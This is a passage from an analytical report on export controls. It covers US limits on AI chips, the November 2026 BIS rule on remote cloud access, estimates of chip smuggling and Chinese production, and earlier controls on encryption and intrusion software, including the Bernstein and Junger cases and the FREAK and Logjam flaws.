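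Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the test in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly difficult to name an application that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that a shortage of controllable computers would severely delay. They had asked the American security agencies which countries could use fast computers productively, and for what, but received few answers. As a result, most of the evidence on military value describes American uses, and nobody knows how much the controls delayed other countries.

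By 2002 the limit left most military computing uncontrolled. GAO calculated from Defense Department information that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the department's needs, though the remaining 2 per cent may have included some of its most important work. Exporters that needed a licence usually got one. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Licences typically specified where a computer had to stay and how the buyer could use it, but the Commerce Department still had to carry out more than 700 checks on such computers in China.

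AI developers also train their models on clusters, so a buyer may be able to make up for slower chips by using more of them. Any fixed performance limit, including those on today's chips, will become outdated as hardware and algorithms improve. But manufacturers made tens of thousands of the processors used in 1990s clusters each month and sold them around the world, whereas very few companies supply advanced AI chips. The lower bound should therefore rise more slowly than it did then, unless smuggling or Chinese production pushes it up. The upper bound rises for a rival that wants to match the leading AI developer, because the rival needs more computing whenever the leader trains a larger model. Designing a particular aircraft, by contrast, took a fixed amount of computing, which ordinary machines eventually supplied. Running one copy of a published model also takes a fixed amount, so the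 1990s pattern still applies to it.

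## Controls on chips, design tools and rented computing

Today's controls on AI chips also depend on a score that anyone can calculate from the hardware. Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800 either way. Like the MTOPS score of the 1990s, TPP doesn't account for memory and gives little indication of how quickly chips can exchange data.

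### What needs a licence

BIS's first chip rule, in October 2022, applied only to processors that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, which matched the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI but had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List now covers processors with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some weaker data-centre processors, down to a TPP of 1,600, if their performance is high for their chip area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips into the equivalent of a large one. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain these processors.

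AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* added this memory to entry 3A090 in December 2024. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of it, and the foreign-direct-product rule brings their products under American law. The control matters most to Chinese chip designers, who can design their own processors but still have to find memory for them.

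For chip-making equipment, BIS lists particular machines and applies an end-use control to unlisted equipment that will help make advanced chips in China. These controls depend on other countries' cooperation, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American machine may buy a Dutch or Japanese one instead. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions Senate proposals to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match the American restrictions.

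Controls on design software have been the least stable. Since 2022 BIS has required licences for software that designs gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest chips. In late May 2025 it sent "is informed" letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the leading suppliers, requiring a licence to export chip-design software in general to China. BIS withdrew the letters in early July, after Washington and Beijing reached a trade agreement, although the software's military value had not changed. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, describes a wider shift in 2025 and early 2026 towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than primarily for national security.

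### Case-by-case licences for the H200

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on some chips for China, though they still need a licence. Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there was some special reason to approve them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS set the new ceiling just above an existing product, much as officials did with an eight-processor computer in 2000.

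An applicant has to meet several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must review each shipment, but it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

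The 50 per cent limit protects American customers' share of the supply but sets no fixed limit on Chinese computing power. China may receive 500,000 H200s if American companies buy a million, and a million if they buy two million. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs at the same time on chips in the same performance range. Because the testing must take place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before going to China and may incur the tariff.

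BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Malaysia, where American officials could probably inspect the chips more easily.

### Why a Chinese company could rent what it could not buy

The same company could avoid the licence by renting chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Chinese companies were legally renting Nvidia's best chips by the hour in Malaysia and Thailand. BIS's enforcement staff, who normally investigate crimes, had begun listing the countries where this happened. They started after Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored nearly as well as the latest American models and a White House official accused Moonshot of reaching banned chips through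 an unnamed party in Thailand.

Licensing already depended partly on who owned the company receiving the chips. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that this requirement remained in force after BIS decided not to enforce the wider rule of January 2025. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore needed a licence to receive a chip, while a Malaysian-owned company could receive the same chip without one and rent it to the Shanghai company. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

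The regulations apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. When a customer rents a processor in Malaysia, the processor stays in Malaysia, so the operator has supplied a service without exporting anything. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took this position in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014.

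That reading of the law was reasonable when cloud customers mostly ran websites and business software. Once customers could train a leading AI model remotely, it meant that the chip controls failed both the equal-treatment test and the bypass test. Cloud operators could still cut off a Chinese customer, but the law didn't require them to.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS changed course on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule took effect. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule makes large-scale rental to certain customers a restricted use of the chip, so the seller needs a licence to send the chip to a data centre that will rent it out this way. It does not classify the rental itself as an export.

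BIS requires a licence if the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The locations of the data centre and of the employee who logs in make no difference. The control therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, but it does not cover a French company just because a Chinese engineer works there. It also applies to indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it simply by renting through a Thai reseller.

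A volume of computing power is significant when it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked when operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so two data centres on opposite sides of a border can count as one.

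The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export-control law includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. A seller cannot escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. But an operator that makes proper enquiries and is still deceived by a well-constructed shell company may not have the required knowledge.

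The obligation continues after delivery. Under the regulations, a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country is a transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. Operators that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case.

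The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. These country controls address smuggling as well as rental, since a licence application lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave.

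Chip factories and packaging companies must already presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips, and the rule gives some designers fewer ways to show that their chips are not. It also formally removes the unused control on model weights.

The table compares how a company headquartered in Shanghai is treated before and after the rule. It assumes that the company is not known to plan any military or weapons use, since such a use could require a licence on other grounds.

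| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| H200s go from the United States to its data centre in Shanghai | Licence, case by case | No change |
| More powerful chips go to the same data centre | Licence, presumption of denial | No change |
| H200s go to a data centre it owns in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of denial | No change |
| A Malaysian company buys chips and rents it more than 12,000,000 TPP | No licence | Licence, case by case |
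| A Malaysian company buys chips and rents it less than that | No licence | Licence to ship the chips to Malaysia, but none for the rental |
| It uses chips remotely in a data centre in the United States | No licence | No licence under this rule |

The last row is odd for a rule about foreign access. When one American company sells a chip to another for use in Texas, the chip does not leave the country, so the new control does not apply. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Washington could inspect or close such a data centre more easily than one in Malaysia, but the Chinese company would have the computing power in the meantime.

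### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each. TPP is trillions of operations a second multiplied by bit length, so either collection has a theoretical speed of about 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

Real training runs use only part of this speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, the total is

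7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A customer just below the threshold could perform that many in about five months. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. That training would take 153 days on 760 chips, which is almost the same length of time.

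The threshold therefore does not prevent a patient customer from training a model that was near the frontier two years ago. Better algorithms will make this easier. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the slow end of the range in *The Closing Window*, then after two years a model like R1 would need a ninth as much computing and could be trained in about 17 days while staying below the threshold. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years under the same limit. So the rule is much better at protecting a lead at the frontier than at keeping customers from reaching a fixed level of capability.

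The customer could get more computing power by using several unlinked sites. Ten sites, each just below the limit, would together hold about 7,600 H100s and could perform 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. The customer could not use them all for one ordinary training run, because the chips in such a run must exchange results constantly. But it could run a separate experiment at each site, or use nine sites to generate and check training data for a model at the tenth. Running a finished model requires no link between sites. If a copy of Kimi K3 occupies 40 chips, each site could run 19 copies, for a total of 190.

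Developers can also train one model across distant sites that exchange data only occasionally. BIS's definition of linked data centres includes digital links, so an operator that arranged such a run would probably have to count its sites together. It is less clear whether the sites would count together if a customer rented from ten unrelated operators and copied partly trained weights between them itself. None of the operators would have networked its data centre with another, and each may be unaware of the other nine.

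### Objections to the rule

Data-centre companies object to the uncertainty as well as to the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as topics for comments to BIS. The firm also considers some of the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal to be significant but contestable. If the older opinions were right, operators did not break the law by renting chips to Chinese companies before November 2026. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows those opinions but does not completely overturn them.

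BIS's authority is another possible weakness. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted the existing law was enough. Before the rule appeared, Stanciuc reported that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all, and expected Nvidia and other companies to resist. BIS has a good argument when a chip is about to cross a border, because Congress has clearly authorised it to control exports for particular uses. Its argument is weaker when an operator received its chips years ago and still serves the same customer. In practice, the threat of future restrictions may matter more than BIS's legal authority, since an operator that cannot buy more Nvidia chips is unlikely to stay in business for long.

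BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule already applies to companies, which have until 19 January 2027 to respond. Advance notice would have let Chinese customers sign contracts and operators stock up before the rule took effect, but it might also have produced a clearer definition of linked sites.

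People who want tighter controls have reason to object to the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online. BIS considers these systems a smaller security threat, but some of the largest Chinese companies that run them also develop general-purpose AI models, and both can run on the same chips. To apply the exemption, an operator would have to know what its customer was computing, and the software Ansari describes for telling jobs apart has been shown to work only when operators cooperate.

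### Estimates of smuggling, rental and Chinese production

In a 2025 report, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because it is hard to estimate the total from the cases that become public.

Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, later gave a much higher estimate: restricted Nvidia chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, that is about 1.2 million chips of that type, or fewer if many were newer models that use more power. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and the first is consistently larger. This method would wrongly count as smuggled any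 chips in data centres the firm has missed or in warehouses of unsold servers. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because SemiAnalysis sells the private data behind it.

The public evidence comes from customs records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the gap exists because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that stops in Malaysia appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers, and the price rose sharply in 2026.

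Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server contained eight. Using the same H100 power figure, those chips would account for about 0.3 gigawatts of the 1.5 gigawatt estimate, so most of that estimate must come from earlier years or private data. They also believe that the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. That route needs particular care because legally licensed H200s must leave from the United States too.

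The customs figures exclude chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent, and there is no comparable estimate for the whole rental market. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, enough for about 240,000 chips at the same server price. That figure may exaggerate Megaspeed's rental business, because American officials suspect the company of sending some of the chips to China. According to ABC News, Singapore has confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Counting all of Megaspeed's purchases as rented chips and adding a separate estimate for smuggling could count the same chips twice.

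The reaction to the November rule is indirect evidence that the rental business was large. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. Companies might have stopped shipments only because they now needed licences, so the reaction does not show how many chips Chinese customers were renting.

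Estimates of China's own production usually start with its factories. An analyst multiplies the number of silicon wafers by the number of working processors on each, then checks whether there is enough memory to complete them:

finished chips = the smaller of (working processor dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips, uses two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A million stacks are therefore enough for only 125,000 chips, however many processors the factories produce. Outsiders do not know what share of the factories' processors work or how much memory Chinese companies had stockpiled before the December 2024 control, and an error in either figure can greatly change estimates of chip output.

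In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he did not explain how he calculated the figure. CNAS put almost 900,000 H200-equivalents at over twice China's expected output for 2026, which implies that China would make fewer than about 450,000 that year. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling is right, and the smuggled chips were mostly H100s, smugglers have brought in more computing power than Chinese factories would produce in two years at that rate.

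## Encryption and hacking software: earlier attempts to control code

The United States tried to control code long before it controlled model weights. In the 1990s it used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and it dropped most of those controls in 2000. In 2013 the United States and its partners tried a narrower control on the tools that companies sell for breaking into other people's computers and phones.

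Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, American law classed it as a weapon. The US Munitions List, which the State Department runs separately from the Commerce Department's rules on dual-use items, covered tanks, radar, body armour and, under Category XIII(b)(1), software capable of keeping information secret. The government controlled encryption to protect its ability to eavesdrop. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital information from the US government.

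### Keys short enough to break

A key is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no hidden weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one after another and will find the right one, on average, halfway through. For a key of *k* bits,

average search time = 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> ÷ (keys tested per second).

The export rules limited key length. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues explain in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if it used 40-bit keys and one of two named algorithms. Officials decided other cases individually. For some uses, such as financial transactions, they had approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government standard from the 1970s with 56-bit keys.

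Blaze and his six co-authors calculated what these limits meant for attackers with different budgets. The cheapest option was a single programmable chip on a $400 card, which could test 30 million keys a second and would find a 40-bit key in about five hours. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so the same card would need about 38 years to find one.

| Attacker's equipment | Average time to find a 40-bit key | Average time to find a 56-bit key |
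|---|---|---|
| One programmable chip, $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| Programmable chips, $10,000 | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| Programmable chips, $300,000 | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| Custom chips, $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Custom chips, $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

A 40-bit key gave little protection, even against amateurs. Two French graduate students had already broken the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's software in a few days, using idle computers at their school.

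American officials maintained that DES was much harder to break. To show otherwise, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, spent less than a year and less than $250,000 building a machine to search for DES keys. In July 1998 it found one in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. This was slightly lucky, because the machine could test only about a quarter of the possible keys in that time. An average search would have taken 4.7 days, nearly 40 times longer than Blaze and colleagues had predicted for a slightly larger budget, but still quick enough to be useful to a spy or a criminal. Six months later, according to EFF (1999), the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers working together over the internet found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

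At the speed of the 1998 machine, finding a 128-bit key would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> years. Yet according to Blaze and colleagues, encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so manufacturers had no technical reason to sell 40-bit products. They recommended at least 75 bits immediately, and at least 90 in new systems whose data had to stay secret for 20 years. Faster processors made the supercomputer thresholds of the same decade harder to enforce, but they made legally exported encryption easier for anyone to break, including people the NSA would not have wanted to read it.

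### The book and the disk

In February 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. Officials replied within three weeks that the book was outside their jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same source code. Officials ruled that the disk was a "defense article" and needed a licence, and more senior officials rejected his two appeals.

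The difference came from how the rules defined their terms. They exempted information in the public domain, but the State Department applied this exemption only to technical data, which in its view did not include cryptographic software. The printed code was therefore exempt as information that anybody could buy in a shop, while the same code on a disk counted as software and remained controlled even if it had been published.

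Karn sued and lost on every point. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the government puts on the Munitions List, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim that the distinction was arbitrary under administrative law. In considering his constitutional claims, the judge assumed the source code was speech but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do, whatever ideas it contained. He therefore applied the fairly lenient test the Supreme Court had used to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but the judge treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to examine it.

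The government needed only a rational reason to treat the book and the disk differently. The judge found one in Phil Karn's own admission that using the printed code took more time and effort. It did take more effort, but only for the first person abroad, because everyone else could copy the file once somebody had typed in the code and corrected the mistakes. Karn later wrote that the contents of his disk had been on an Italian server since September 1994, eighteen months before he lost the case. In 1997 volunteers in Europe reproduced PGP, a popular email encryption program, by scanning thousands of pages of source code that had legally left the United States as books.

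A control that depends on an item's form stops working once buyers can easily change the form. The Commerce Department evidently saw this problem when it took over most encryption controls at the end of 1996. The department continued to exempt printed code but reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The uncertainty affected even people who did not want to export a product. EFF published the complete design of its code-breaking machine only on paper, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime.

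### Source code as speech

In December 1996, President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which regulated encryption more strictly than other dual-use software. Commerce denied it the exceptions available to other programs that were already public, came from fundamental research or were available from foreign suppliers. It also treated posting encryption software on a website as an export unless the owner took steps to keep foreigners out.

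The government exempted products from the limits on key length, after a single review, if their design let authorised people recover the keys. To encourage companies to develop such products, the rules also let them export ordinary 56-bit encryption for two years. Foreign customers had reason to distrust this arrangement. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security companies were telling buyers that all American encryption contained a back door for the US government.

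Two professors challenged the controls more broadly than Karn had. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to protest that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short code from which nobody can recover the original. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around such a function. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the source code, a description of it in English and his academic paper. It dropped its claim to the paper in 1995, after he sued.

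Bernstein won in the trial court and again on appeal. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. Officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason connected with national security or foreign policy. An application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and an applicant who failed could not go to court. The majority emphasised that its ruling was narrow, covering source code and expressing no view on machine-readable object code.

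The third judge thought exporting source code was more like supplying a tool than speaking. He argued that very few people who obtain an encryption program want to study it, while most want to keep their messages secret. He accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work, but would not have let him overturn the whole scheme.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion in Bernstein's favor and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case returned to the trial court. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that a government lawyer told the judge in October 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules. The judge later dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer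 faced a definite threat.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but not an electronic version containing the controlled code. The trial court held that encryption source code was too functional for free-speech protection. The Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

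The judges did not strike down the controls, however. They said that national security could outweigh the right to publish code if the government showed that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it. They returned the case to the trial court to consider the new regulations. In comments in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger called the decision the leading precedent for treating programs as speech, because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its own opinion.

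Karn's case ended without a ruling in his favour. According to a government filing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration without reversing the 1996 decision. Karn explains in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he then let the court dismiss it because the new rules had made his disk exportable. The lawsuits may have encouraged officials to relax the controls, but no final judgment required them to. The rulings in favour of Bernstein and Junger also depended on programmers' ability to read source code, so they may not support free-speech claims about model weights.

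### Foreign products and the rule of 2000

While the courts considered whether the government could restrict American code, foreign companies were writing their own. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. They requested information through mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web to update a database that some of them had worked on since 1993. The United Kingdom had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms the researchers classed as strong, such as Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys.

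The count has weaknesses. A lobbying group that opposed the controls, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. The researchers counted products without estimating how many people used them. Their total had risen by 149 since December 1997, but better searching may explain some of the increase. For example, five newly listed Mexican products came from a company founded in 1996, which the earlier survey might have missed.

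None of this matters much if the aim was to deny strong encryption to a determined buyer, who needed only one good product. Hoffman and colleagues bought or downloaded a number of foreign products over the years and judged them comparable to American ones on average. Some were designed specifically to strengthen software that the export rules had weakened. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold software that worked alongside a 40-bit browser and sent its traffic through a program with 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, but the controls had also helped it win customers for its other software.

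The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. At the end of 1998 it freed most 56-bit products for export, five months after EFF showed how cheaply someone could break them. On 14 January 2000 it made a much larger change, allowing companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) on the Commerce Department's controls describes a policy of reviewing products before sale, collecting reports after export, and requiring licences so that officials could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and countries of concern. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the computer industry saw the new rules as a victory after a long struggle with the government.

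The 2000 rule also removed the licence requirement for most published source code. Controlling it no longer achieved much, because a US licence requirement had no effect on copies that foreigners already held. At first, publishers had to send the government a copy of the code or its web address. Since 2021, they have had to do so only for cryptography that does not follow a published standard.

Encryption remains on the Commerce Control List. Companies must submit some products to BIS before exporting them, including certain network equipment and unpublished source code, and they need licences for some sales to foreign governments. Exports to embargoed countries face stricter rules. These controls apply to identifiable companies selling to identifiable customers, and they have remained in force for more than 25 years since the government stopped trying to restrict most public code.

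### Failure or useful delay

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded, after discussions with senior officials, that one main purpose of the controls was to delay the spread and use of strong cryptography around the world. The government had never expected to stop the spread permanently, so the fact that encryption spread anyway does not by itself show that the controls failed, though it is usually read that way.

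By that standard the controls had some success. People abroad who cared about secrecy could find strong foreign products, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for most of the 1990s American companies could legally offer them only a weak version. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American companies still dominated the world software market and that export controls might have discouraged them from improving the security of general-purpose products. Even opponents agreed that the controls had a large effect. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil-liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption.

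The controls worked on mass-market products for much the same reason that chip controls work. Two companies, Netscape and Microsoft, supplied almost all web browsers, and both had to comply with American law. Officials could therefore influence what encryption hundreds of millions of people used by default without removing any code from the internet. Under the earlier bypass test, the controls failed against determined adversaries but worked for several years on people who did not know or care how long their keys were.

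The value of that delay is hard to judge because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much useful information they obtained from short keys. Weak encryption would have helped the NSA read routine commercial and personal traffic, but the most important targets, such as foreign armed forces and intelligence services, were the most likely to find stronger encryption. Some of the harm is publicly known, and it continued long after the controls ended.

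Exported software had to use weak public keys as well as weak message keys. A browser and a website use public keys to agree on the secret key for their conversation. Public keys need to be much longer than message keys because attackers can break them without trying every possible key, but the export rules limited them to 512 bits. Programmers built support for these export-grade keys into the web's security software, and much of that support remained in 2015.

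In March of that year, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. A website that still supported such keys would send one, and a bug in several browsers, including Safari, made them accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Websites often used the same weak key for many connections, so breaking it once could expose all of them. At the time of the announcement, over a third of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still offered export-grade keys.

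Logjam, announced two months later, exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself. It forced a browser and a website to use a different export-grade method, in which both sides calculate a shared secret from a 512-bit number. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same number, and after a week of preliminary computing on it, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The attack put at risk roughly 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular websites. Browser makers removed support for the weak keys fifteen years after the law had stopped requiring them. The restriction was meant for foreigners, but it had also made American users vulnerable.

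### Controlling the tools that operate spyware

By the early 2010s a small industry was selling governments software for secretly taking over phones and computers. Researchers had found products from companies such as the Anglo-German FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team on the devices of journalists and political activists. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require licences for parts of this trade.

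The controls defined intrusion software as software specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. Two entries covered systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and a third covered the technology for developing it. No entry controlled the intrusion software itself.

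This arrangement was odd but sensible. In effect, governments chose an input control because the output, the hostile code itself, was too easy to copy and too widespread. A control on the code would have restricted researchers who exchange samples to build defences and, read literally, might have applied to a traveller carrying an infected phone. By controlling the system that produces the code and sends it commands, governments could concentrate on the spyware vendor.

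The entry on development technology caused the most trouble. In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. It proposed a presumption of denial for products with certain capabilities, including the use of zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile.

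The researchers objected mainly that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Someone who finds a flaw often has to show the software's maker how to exploit it, or the maker may not understand the problem or believe it is serious. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the maker was abroad, or one of its engineers in California was a foreign national, the researcher might need a licence to report the flaw. Google said it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Companies that test their customers' security also use tools that break into computers, and the draft did not clearly distinguish their products from spyware.

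The exclusion for published information made matters worse, because it gave researchers a reason to choose the more dangerous form of disclosure. A researcher could publish the details of a flaw for everybody, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to send them privately to the company that could fix it. BIS abandoned the draft, and American officials went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the entries.

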